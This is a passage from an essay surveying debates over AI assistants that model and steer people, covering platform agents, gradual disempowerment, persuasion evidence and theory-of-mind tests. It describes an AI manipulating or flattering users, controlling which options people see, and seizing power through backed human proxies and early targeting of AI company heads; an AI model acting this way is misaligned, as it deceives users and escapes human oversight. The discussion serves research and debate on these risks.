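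People might put up with all this only until a better agent came along, so it matters how hard it is to switch. A rival would lack the old agent's years of knowledge, and Kapoor and colleagues also expect companies to design agents that work best with other agents from the same company. A person who left would then have more trouble dealing with friends and shops that stayed. Lazar and Cuéllar think the danger would be much smaller if people could easily switch and at least some agents used their power reasonably. They doubt that such a market would last without deliberate support, because large platforms have routinely bought up potential competitors.

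Stocker and Lehr also see a way that AI agents might weaken the hold of today's platforms. An agent that buys things for its user could compare offers across platforms and switch between them far more easily than a person could. But someone who no longer minded which shop or social network they used could still find it very hard to replace their agent.

Kapoor and colleagues consider platform agents the default outcome, mainly because the large platforms already have users, data and billions of dollars invested in AI. They expect newer companies such as OpenAI to seek the same position rather than undermine it.

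### Agent advocates as a remedy

Kapoor and colleagues want developers to build agent advocates, which would act only for their users. An agent advocate could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, so the user could see and control what it did and what data it collected. It could visit a social media site and bring back the posts without the targeted ads, or set up a group chat for people who use different messaging services. In a sale, the buyer's advocate could negotiate directly with the seller's. The advocates would still need a service to find each other, but an advocate could watch that service for unfair treatment and leave it more easily than a person could.

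Lazar's earlier essay described an advocate for reading and viewing, which he called an attention guardian. Recommendation systems learn from what people click on, so they pick up preferences that people may wish they didn't have. A user could tell an attention guardian that they keep opening celebrity gossip but would like to read less of it, and the guardian could act on that wish. It would not need to track what millions of other people did, because a trained language model can already identify what a post is about.

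Kapoor and colleagues think agent advocates need three kinds of intervention.

1. Public access to AI models and computing power. An advocate built on a platform company's model depends on a business that it may harm, and the company could change its terms or forbid such uses in its licence. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want governments to fund models that anyone can download and run. They also want affordable computing power, because they expect that advocates will be too demanding to run on personal devices for some time.

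2. Common technical and safety standards. Agents would carry credentials showing what they can do and who is responsible for them, and would use open protocols to communicate. Clearinghouses, similar to the systems that process card payments, would handle transactions between agents, look for fraud and collusion, and give people a way to seek redress.

3. Market regulation. Regulators could forbid platforms to block authorised agents, much as net neutrality rules stop internet providers from favouring certain traffic. They could also apply rules on data portability, which let people take their data to another provider.

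Kapoor and colleagues respond to several objections to this plan. One is that people may prefer platform agents because they are more convenient, just as hundreds of millions of people use the big companies' chatbots although alternatives exist. They reply that agents can fall between the two kinds, and that moving partway towards advocates is worthwhile even if most people never use a pure one. Another objection is that a company that starts by building advocates will face the same commercial pressures as everyone else and may later turn them into platform agents. Earlier attempts to decentralise digital technology have often failed, and nobody has solved the technical problem of making an AI reliably loyal. They accept that these are serious obstacles, but are hopeful because of the three interventions and because a company with a good enough model can build an advocate without the platforms'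 cooperation.

Even a successful advocate would not fully remove the fear, because it would need a user model at least as detailed as a platform agent's. The attention guardian that knows its user regrets reading gossip knows something more private than a record of clicks. Running the agent on local hardware would keep this knowledge from the company, but would not protect the user from prompt injection or faults in the AI itself. Stocker and Lehr call this a paradox because the better an agent serves people, the more they trust and depend on it, and the more vulnerable they are if it turns against them.

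An advocate could also become the only practical route to a person's digital services, because after ten years it would hold information about its user that no rival had. Data portability would help if that information were stored as notes that another agent could read, but it would help less if the information were spread through the settings of a model that had adapted to the user. Kapoor and colleagues thought clearinghouses would not become the new platforms, because a clearinghouse would do one job while platforms combine many. That reasoning does not apply to the advocate, which is useful because it combines so many jobs.

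Loyalty to one person can also harm others. Kapoor and colleagues describe agent advocates as a Pareto improvement on the default path, meaning that they would make some people better off and nobody worse off. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives some reason for doubt. In simple simulated worlds that contained a user, an AI assistant and a bystander, helping the user disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of the settings, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. The rate was highest when the assistant worked out the user's goal and could intervene directly. It fell to 27% when an assistant with the same abilities aimed to increase the user's power to act. The experiment doesn't refute the claim, because its worlds are far simpler than an economy and it did not compare advocates with platform agents. But it shows that an assistant can harm a third party without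 disloyalty or ill will. For example, an advocate that reserved several doctor's appointments in case its user needed one would leave fewer for other patients.

Stocker and Lehr raise the related concern that if people's agents negotiate with each other, those who can afford better agents may get better deals, which could start an arms race. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that users could tell their agents to deal only with agents of similar ability. That might work between individuals, but it would be hard to apply to an insurer or landlord the user cannot avoid.

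### How institutions could stop needing people

Agent advocates answer the question of whom the AI serves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if AI systems did what their designers intended. The paper is concerned with why the economy, culture and the state have served human interests at all.

Institutions serve people partly because of explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because they cannot work without people. A company has to offer conditions that its staff will accept, and a government that depends on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. This dependence limits how badly an institution can treat people before it harms itself, though nobody designed it as a safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the safeguard will disappear as AI becomes a cheaper or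 better alternative to people in almost every role.

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) illustrates the economic part with an imaginary hammer manufacturer. A technology company starts selling robots that make hammers far faster than the staff, along with AI agents to run the business side. The owner may want to keep the staff, but a competitor that replaces its own can charge less. Kulveit and colleagues argue that decision-makers who resist such pressure eventually lose their place to those who don't, so the process doesn't depend on any owner wanting to get rid of people.

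Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits to have little incentive to represent its citizens. They compare this to rentier states, whose governments live on income from resources such as oil and depend less on taxing people's work. Governments also need people to carry out their orders. Lazar and Cuéllar point out that a president's instructions currently pass through officials whose judgement can act as a check. AI agents that simply executed instructions would remove that check.

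In the past, beliefs that left their followers unable to work or look after themselves tended to die out with them. If AI systems did the work and produced most of the culture, harmful beliefs could survive much longer. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI may come to provide companionship, among other things, more competitively than people do. An AI friend is always available, never gets bored and has no needs of its own. Companies could keep whichever versions brought users back most often, which would select for versions that exploit loneliness well, even if no one intended that.

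The argument comes closest here to the fear of an AI that understands people, though control could be lost without a detailed model of each person or a plan to steer them.

### How losses in one area weaken control in another

A society that noticed the problem in one area might try to correct it from another. If people lost their jobs, for example, voters could demand laws that protected human work or paid everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would then have a reason to use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. If they succeeded, they would become richer and have more influence over the next law. Governments could meanwhile use AI to shape what citizens think, which would make it harder for people to organise against these changes.

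Even a successful fix for one problem can create another. If state payments replace lost wages, for example, people can no longer bargain by refusing to work, and they depend on the government to keep paying them when it has less need of them. *Who's in Charge?* extends this reasoning to individual conversations, arguing that if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the AI distorts its users' judgement, important work may increasingly reflect values that people working without AI would reject.

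Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Benjamin Boudreaux of the research organisation RAND, describes how the same loss could happen inside a single decision. Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon modelled the loss of human agency and identified three mechanisms. AI can replace the people who make a decision, become in effect a voting member of the group, or leave the vote to people but determine which options they see. Boudreaux and Moon call the third mechanism agenda control. Boudreaux thinks it would be almost invisible, because people would not know about the options the AI had excluded. The insurance customer with a shortlist of three plans is in much the same position.

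### Would anyone really lose control?

Davidson (2025), in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, made one of the most detailed criticisms of this view, in notes he called very rough. He argued that the convincing versions of the story turn into one of two more familiar problems, either misaligned AI, which does not reliably pursue what people want, or a small group of people ending up with most of the power. He accepted that all humans could lose control even if engineers solved the technical problem of alignment, but guessed that this was a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

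On the economy, Davidson argued that humans would still have income if wages ended. If AI did all the work but could not own property, the income would go to the humans who owned the companies and machines. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it and give the revenue to people. Only a small fraction of people own much capital, so he expected great inequality, but not the disempowerment of everyone.

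Kulveit replied that both property and taxation depend on a state that enforces them, so more would depend on the state than before. Davidson asked why, since property rights already depend entirely on the state. One of the other authors answered that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. This is a good explanation of why the same theft would do more damage in a society without wages, but it doesn't show that the theft would happen.

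They also disagreed about culture. Davidson expected people to keep control as consumers, even if AI produced most of what they read and watched, because they would see people whom AI exploited doing badly and copy those who were flourishing. Kulveit objected that this treats preferences as fixed, when an industry that produces most of a society's culture can change what people want to buy. Davidson answered that humans would still own the AI systems that produced the culture, which again points to a concentration of power.

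They disagreed most deeply about the state. Davidson could not see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose power if their AI systems were truthful and loyal. These people could ask the systems what was going to happen, and there were so few of them that they could probably agree to prevent it. Kulveit thought this misunderstood large institutions, whose leaders often serve the institution more than they direct it. He expected a government's AI to be loyal to the government, not to the person at the top. His example was the British tax authority, which still collects money in the king's name. Centuries ago the king had a good deal of say over the customs and could spend the revenue, but now he has almost no say.

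A commenter pointed out that British kings did not lose their power so quietly. Parliament's supporters fought and executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne after he tried to override Parliament. The example shows that formal authority can outlast real power, but it is weak evidence that real power is lost without a fight.

Another of the paper's authors suggested a less mysterious way for leaders to lose control. They might knowingly accept a bargain that made them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then left their AI in charge. Each leader who accepted would put pressure on the rest to do the same, because those who refused might lose power before they could benefit from their caution.

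### Loyal AI and unwise choices

Arguing against Kulveit and colleagues, a commenter said that if everyone had a capable and loyal AI representative, people might keep roughly the share of influence they started with. This is close to the case for agent advocates. Kulveit and colleagues also include AI delegates, which would represent people's interests in a fast-moving world, among their possible remedies.

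Another commenter doubted that loyal AI would make people wiser. Someone who doesn't want to question a cherished belief can choose an AI that never challenges it, and a leader who ignores good economists can ignore good AI advice too. A developer could build an AI that favoured what people would want on reflection over what they want at the moment, but it would then be designed to change its users' minds, which raises the original question of who decides how. Lazar's attention guardian has the same problem. He suggested that it could be "modestly paternalistic" as long as it was open about this, but people could still switch to one that wasn't paternalistic.

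Davidson built his own strongest version of gradual disempowerment from choices of this kind. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, and hundreds of others that adapt and sell AI products, offering assistants that flatter people and manipulate them, more and more subtly, into using the products more. Most customers prefer an assistant that plays down long-term risks. A minority choose truthful ones, but everyone else treats their warnings as an attack. People lose control of more and more resources to AI activity that is worth nothing to them, even though no AI in this story seeks power. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though he still considered it less worrying than an AI that seeks power.

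He was less convinced that such a half-aligned AI would last, because millions of fast AI systems would be working on alignment in the meantime and might improve one another if they were even moderately well aligned. He also rejected the assumption that handing over decisions is bad in itself, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might give them more effective control over their circumstances. That is plausible when people can see the results and take the decisions back, but harder to establish when the AI also supplies the information they use to judge it.

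### Whether people would resist

Davidson thought a gradual process would leave time to respond, since people would understand the problem much better once it had begun. Jedlička (2026) makes a broader criticism from sociology in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens each risk but leave out feedback that would hold it back, and so depict a society sliding towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition. He makes the same criticism of a scenario by Kasirzadeh in which smaller harms, including manipulation by AI assistants, accumulate until society collapses.

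Jedlička cites the historian Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He also argues that people respond to what they believe is happening. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, fear of advanced AI could provoke conflict and political movements before the technology arrives. He calls this a "social singularity", which might slow or reverse the spread of AI, or send it in an unpredicted direction.

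Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and suggest it might fail because companies influence politics and culture. But they do not show that the pressure to hand over control would be stronger than the opposition, and Jedlička does not show the reverse. The outcome may depend on how visible the loss is. Workers who lose their jobs know what has happened and can organise, but Boudreaux says a loss of agency might feel like a convenience or a relief, which would give people little to organise against. He suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. He thinks the trend is more important than any single case, because each new delegation might look reasonable by itself.

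## The view that the fear is overstated

People can resist influence without organising against it. They ignore messages, distrust whoever sent them and keep the opinions they already had. Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at the University of Oxford, expects obstacles like these to limit persuasive AI for the foreseeable future, whether someone uses it for good or ill.

He doesn't dispute the laboratory results, including an experiment in which the latest models beat experienced campaigners at persuading people to give money. He writes that five years ago he would have doubted a chatbot could do this. But he doubts that this ability will make as much difference outside the laboratory as some people claim.

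### From a conversation to influence

The best evidence that AI is persuasive comes from experiments in which researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot. Campaigners and fraudsters have to compete for people's time. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that includes the cost of reaching people. They put the cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is only a quarter to a half, even though a language model can produce arguments for almost nothing, presumably because the campaign still has to pay to reach voters.

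Simon thinks it is even harder to change a view that someone already holds. He argued this more fully about politics in an earlier article, *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, saying that political views are notoriously hard to change and that people are sceptical of political messages in general. They find reasons to discount information they disagree with and avoid politicians and news media they distrust, and he expects them to treat language models the same way. There is little sign of this so far. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which reports the experiment with the campaigners, notes that labelling a message as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive.

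Simon's point about personalisation bears most directly on the fear. In the largest trial he discusses, models changed people's minds mainly by giving them a lot of facts, and tailoring the answers to each person's attitudes and demographics added little. He compares the worry about tailored messages to the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a data company that many people credited with swaying votes in 2016. Later research largely debunked such claims. If tailoring adds so little, an assistant's user model may be much more useful for serving people than for persuading them. But an assistant could learn far more about someone from years of their mail than from their age, party and a few stated opinions.

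Elections test AI persuasion outside the laboratory. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, concluded that traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI in the 2024 elections. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, examined the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of this spending but lost badly, and Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. One campaign used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. Only 1.7% of the voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or two or three of every thousand voters targeted.

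The reply rate is better evidence than the election result. An election depends on too many things for its result to show whether advertisements moved a few voters, and the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. Tadepalli also points to foreign propaganda. OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used ChatGPT covered five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such material spreads. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

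In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) gave more weight to the apparent lack of effects in the world than to the experiments. Linch counted relationship-building, mass persuasion and deception as persuasion, along with argument, and guessed that current AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion overall. Linch also warned that experiments may understate what AI can do, partly because ethical rules limit what researchers can let it try.

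These arguments weaken the fear of propaganda from strangers more than the fear of an AI intermediary. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out AI that controls a platform and manipulates its recommendations. An assistant already has its users' attention, and they have asked for its advice.

Kalla (2026) came closer to testing that situation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, a chatbot quietly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. It shifted their views only about a tenth as far as a single openly persuasive conversation did. This is probably the sceptics' best evidence, because people were already using the chatbot. But the chatbot could only argue, not filter the news or buy anything for its users. A political opinion is also probably harder to change than a choice between two insurance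 plans that someone has asked an assistant to compare.

Trust may also work differently for an assistant. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that the people in its experiments were strangers, so AI may have no advantage over a friend or doctor whom the listener already trusts. This is reassuring only if the trusted adviser is human. A participant in the forum discussion *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* doubted that an AI would need to be especially good at persuasion. Like Barnes's assistant bot, it could earn trust by being useful and control much of the information that decision-makers saw. Simon's obstacles make it harder to win an argument, but they give less protection against an adviser that leaves something out.

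Simon worries instead that careless use of AI by governments, politicians and the news media could erode public trust in them. If people believe that politicians use AI to rig elections, democracy may suffer even if hardly any do. Exaggerating the power of persuasive AI could therefore do some of the damage that people fear from the AI itself.

### An efficient market for power

A more general sceptical argument is that seeking power is like trading in an efficient financial market, where easy profits disappear quickly because so many traders are looking for them. Many ambitious people are looking for ways to gain power, so a newcomer should not expect to find an easy one that everybody else has missed. People also notice strange events, warn each other and push back, whereas a computer can go from working normally to being under an attacker's control from one minute to the next.

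One reply is that Napoleon, Lenin and Hitler beat this market. They gained enormous power with human powers of persuasion, so an AI that was only slightly better might be able to do the same through human proxies. It could help many ambitious people at once, then shift its support from those who failed to those who made progress. It could also wait for a crisis, as Lenin did for years until a war gave him his chance. Dictators still depended on other people, but Stalin had enough power to get an atomic bomb built. A proxy with that much power could order people to build whatever the AI needed to manage without humans. The heads of AI companies would be obvious early targets, because their products reach so many people and write so much of the world's software.

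These examples don't show how likely such a plan is to work, because people remember the few who succeeded much better than the many who failed. Backing many proxies is meant to make success likely even if most of them fail. Suppose each proxy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over a country. If the attempts were independent, an AI that backed 1,000 proxies would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The market argument implies that the attempts would not be independent, because after the first few failures the police, journalists and rival politicians would know what to look for.

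In an online exchange about this reply, one commenter appealed to evolution, as Barnes had. The commenter argued that evolution has shaped the human mind far more for persuasion than for mathematics, so AI should surpass people at mathematics long before it does at persuasion. The commenter then partly withdrew the point because language models already seemed fairly persuasive in legal argument and online debate.

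Another commenter said that persuasion often depends on more than words. The cult leader Charles Manson controlled his followers with drugs and power games. Daryl Davis, a Black musician, befriended members of the Ku Klux Klan and led some of them to leave, probably not through argument alone. The same sentence has a different effect coming from a large, frightening man, a small child or a machine. Defenders of the reply answered that AI can produce voices and video as well as text, and could recruit a charismatic person to speak for it. They also suggested that it could simulate someone and try out approaches until one worked. The commenter had no real argument against that.

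The exchange ended without agreement. One participant thought power might spread more evenly if everyone had persuasive AI, while another expected the owners of the most expensive machines to gain more. Nobody offered a way to estimate how quickly a society would notice an AI that worked through willing human allies.

That speed matters for the intermediary too. People can resist a trick only if they recognise it, which they often do by comparing experiences. When a million people receive the same misleading advertisement, one of them will probably complain in public, but if an assistant privately gives each of them a slightly different shortlist, they may never learn that there is anything to compare.

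### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that societies will have time to respond. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but gradual. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, they describe a long series of steps between a new AI ability and its effect on society. A company has to turn a model into a product, people have to learn to use the product, and then organisations and laws have to adapt. Each step gives people a chance to change the outcome, even if the technology advances quickly.

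Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish releasing a technology from people using it. OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, to a huge number of people at once, but nearly a year later fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. Malpractice law and professional codes also give doctors strong reasons not to hand their decisions to a machine.

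Narayanan and Kapoor also do not expect AI to do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon becomes superintelligent, objected that there is no reason evolution would have brought human abilities to their maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability comes largely from tools and training, and that AI will improve those too.

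The campaigners' defeat in 2026 doesn't refute this prediction, because giving a fraction of a pound to a children's charity is hardly against anyone's interests. But even if the prediction is right, it might offer little protection from an intermediary. A skilled human team cannot advise a hundred million people every day, so an AI that was only as good could have far more influence.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow adoption does not protect against every danger, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adapt. They would rather governments invest in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, than restrict which models companies may release. Their main examples are finding flaws in the computer systems of hospitals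 and schools, and screening orders for biological materials. They admit that the US government has a poor record on this kind of work, which seriously weakens an argument that relies on institutions to respond.

Kapoor is also one of the three researchers who warned about platform agents. The two positions are compatible because *AI as Normal Technology* denies that AI is likely to escape from human institutions, while the warning is that platform companies, which are human institutions, could use an AI they control to gain power over everybody else. If effects arrive slowly, governments have time to pass the rules on switching and access that would support agent advocates. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction, so it is no guarantee that governments will use the time.

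The positions differ on how quickly an AI intermediary could spread. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it added a feature that automatically decided when to use a thinking model, and the *Guide* reports that use of those models rose dramatically. Hundreds of millions of people didn't have to learn anything or change their habits, because the company had changed a default. A platform that already has users could introduce an intermediary in the same way, although persuading banks and hospitals to deal with it would take longer.

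### What a helpful intermediary could do

An AI that stands between people and their digital services could also protect them. In *Human persuasion tricks may not work on AI agents*, Imas (2026) previewed research with two fellow economists, Leonardo Bursztyn and Brian Jabarian. He wrote that firms have spent millions on techniques to attract people's attention and affect their choices, and that most of these techniques do not work on AI agents. For example, a countdown to the end of a sale might hurry a tired shopper, while an agent might compare the price with other shops' prices. Firms will presumably look for tricks that do work on agents, and attackers already have one, prompt injection.

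The cognitive scientist Tom Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, sees a benefit in models' persuasiveness if they persuade best with facts and evidence. Simon mentions experiments in which chatbots weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories and eased their concerns about a vaccine. Stafford also describes a pessimistic possibility, in which each political side looks for facts that suit it and invents them when it can't find any. He worries that this already seems to happen without language models. Simon adds that some of the most persuasive models in the largest trial were among the least accurate, so an answer full of facts may not be reliable.

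Lazar, Kapoor and Kolt also hold the positive view, as long as the agent works only for its user, as an agent advocate would. Such an agent could also help with bureaucracy. A leaflet can only explain insurance terms in general, but an assistant could work out what a deductible would mean for one person's prescriptions and keep answering their questions.

People with disabilities might gain the most from AI agents. An agent could fill in a form that a blind person's screen reader cannot handle, or remind someone with a poor memory what an appointment is for. To do this well, it would need the same detailed knowledge of the person and permission to act that the fear is about. These users may also have the fewest other ways to get things done, so a biased assistant or a sudden price rise would hurt them more than most.

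### Evidence that would change the sceptics' minds

According to Tadepalli, AI persuasion in the midterms should have produced a late swing, partly missed by the polls, towards whichever side used it most. Swings like that in several elections would be strong evidence against the sceptics. But looking for them would be a poor way to detect an intermediary that served voters of every party, or one that influenced what people bought.

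Simon thinks much depends on whether people behave the same way outside experiments as they do when researchers pay them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) raises the same question. Long conversations full of information were the most persuasive, but nobody knows how many people would choose to have them, which the paper calls a "critical bottleneck". Simon's case would be weaker if many people sought out such conversations unpaid and then changed how they voted or spent their money.

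Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it. They are turning their project for testing AI agents, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform parts of the real world. If agents develop those abilities, Narayanan and Kapoor expect their claims about slow adoption to face a much harder test, because the remaining barriers would have to come from people, organisations and laws.

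## Do language models understand people well enough?

An AI can't deliberately steer people unless it can predict how they will react. For the full fear to come true, it would therefore need both a good human model and a good user model. Researchers have tested both, mostly by comparing a language model's predictions with what people believed, chose or answered.

### What a model learns from predicting text

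Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of a passage from the words before it. *Language models and psychological sciences* explains that the result is a statistical model that gives a probability to every possible next word. Human psychology affects which word comes next. Suppose a passage reads, "John puts a book in a box and leaves the room. Mary then moves it to a basket. When he returns, John looks for the book in the..." Most writers would continue with "box", because John did not see Mary move the book. A model that has learned this pattern will predict such sentences better than one that always names the book's true location.

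Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used 192 passages of this kind to measure how much can be learned from text alone. They tested 41 models that anyone can download and compared the probabilities each model gave to the two locations. Fourteen responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The best models favoured the right location in 74.5% of passages and the average model in 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in a model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Both models and people were more likely to attribute a false belief to John when the sentence said that he "thinks" the book is somewhere than when it said that he "looks" there.

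A correct prediction doesn't show that a model has found the cause of the behaviour. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. One machine pays out more often, until the odds swap without warning. A rule that predicts the player will repeat their last choice is right most of the time, because players usually stay with the machine that has been paying. But the rule doesn't explain why players switch, and it is wrong whenever they do.

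An AI doesn't need to explain people's behaviour as a psychologist would in order to exploit it. But steering people means changing their circumstances, and a prediction based on a surface pattern may fail once they change.

### Tests of theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another being believes, wants or intends. Its best-known test is the false-belief task, which the psychologists Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983. In one version, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it. The child is asked what the woman believes is in the bag. A child who understands false beliefs says chocolate, while one who simply reports the facts of the story says popcorn.

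Early results drew a lot of attention. The psychologist Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3.5 solved 93% of such tasks, about as many as a nine-year-old, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026). For a later version of the study, an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so that the models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds on these, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

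In 2023 Tomer Ullman made small changes to the stories. In one version, the bag is transparent, so the woman can see the popcorn and has no false belief. GPT-3.5 often answered as if the bag were opaque. This suggests that it had learned the usual pattern of the story more than the link between seeing and believing.

Newer models are much harder to fool. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, which can all work through a problem before answering. Every model passed the basic false-belief task, and GPT-5 also correctly explained every story in a set about lies, sarcasm, double bluffs and other indirect speech. The researchers then wrote new tasks based on Ullman's changes. The models handled most of them, but nearly every model failed on two kinds of change. In one such story,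 Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while he is away. The researchers suspect that these changes are obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. Such a person would presumably realise that Adu might see the flower as he walks in.

De Haan and colleagues think the newer models find the right answer more reliably, but don't think they have a new kind of theory of mind. In one test, a boy put toys in a box and labelled it "nike shoes" himself. With its reasoning switched off, Claude said the boy would believe the box held shoes, but it corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

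*Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a test of the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to let what they know affect their guesses about what someone else believes. GPT-5 did not show this bias and put almost all the probability on the place where the character should look, while the older GPT-4o was erratic.

In all these tests, a model only has to answer questions about a story. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may predict someone's state of mind correctly and still not act on the prediction. Two experiments tested how models acted.

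*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could create particular beliefs in simulated characters. The models could move characters and objects between rooms but could not speak to the characters. For example, a model could make someone believe that the medicine was still in the cupboard by sending them out of the room before moving it. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, though its results varied more between settings, such as a hospital and a wedding. All the models were better at creating true beliefs than false ones. The ability to create beliefs by controlling what people see is close to what an intermediary would need to mislead someone by omission. But the simulated characters only watched, whereas a real person might ask a colleague where the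 medicine had gone.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used two games in which a player does better by anticipating an opponent. In one, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while the employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 earned much less than people until the researchers had it predict the employer's move before choosing its own. In the other game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 outscored people against every opponent, and its lead was largest against the most sophisticated one. However, people had only three seconds to choose in this game. The opponents were also computer algorithms, so the result shows that GPT-5 can reason about an adaptive opponent but doesn't show that it knows human weaknesses.

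These tests show that GPT-5, released in August 2025, can keep track of who knows what about as well as ordinary adults in short, artificial situations. Its successors are probably better. A system can do this without a human-like mind, and fluent conversation is a poor guide to whether it has one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares the impression of a mind behind the words to seeing faces in clouds.

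### Centaur and the psychology laboratory

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) covers much more of psychology than what John believes about a book. It describes Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B trained to predict people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. More than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices in these experiments, each of which was written out as text for the model. The training took about five days on a single processor and added only 0.15% to the model's parameters.

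Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. To predict each choice, Centaur received the instructions and everything the participant had done so far. The score was the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, so a lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and specialised models that psychologists had built for particular kinds of task scored 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57% for the person's choice. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

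Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments missing from its training data, including one on logical reasoning, a subject the researchers had deliberately left out. But Llama's own score may be the result most relevant to the fear, because Llama, a general language model without this special training, came close to models that psychologists had designed for the purpose.

Critics disputed what Centaur had learned. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested it on four tasks on which it had done especially well, with the instructions removed or replaced by an order to choose the letter J every time. If Centaur followed instructions, it should have chosen J when told to. Instead it kept predicting people's choices in the original experiment, less accurately than before but still better than the specialised models. On two of the tasks it beat them even when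 given only the sequence of past choices. Liu and Ding conclude that it relied on superficial patterns, such as how often people repeat a choice. Those patterns are still facts about people, so the criticism doesn't invalidate Centaur's predictions, but it does suggest they are less likely to hold in an unfamiliar situation.

Namazova and colleagues tested whether Centaur behaves like a person when it continues from its own choices instead of a real participant's. In the slot-machine game, it adapted only weakly after the odds swapped, and in some runs it never switched. In a second game, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not reproduce this effect. Binz and colleagues, however, had run a similar simulation of the second game and reported scores and exploration close to people's. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training data,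 Centaur was worse than a specialised model at both predicting and imitating people.

This weakness matters because planning to influence someone over several weeks requires predicting many of their reactions in advance. If each step depends on a predicted reaction to the one before, small errors can add up. An assistant that talks to its user every day has an easier job because it can see each real reaction and only has to predict the next one.

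*Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's choices does not show that a system reaches them in the same way. These are serious objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but they are much weaker as reassurance about manipulation, which requires only predicting what people will do. A better reason for caution is that Psych-101, the collection of experiments Centaur was trained on, mostly covers learning and decision-making. Binz and colleagues say it contains little social psychology, leans heavily towards Western participants and neglects differences between individuals.

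### Inferring traits and simulating real people

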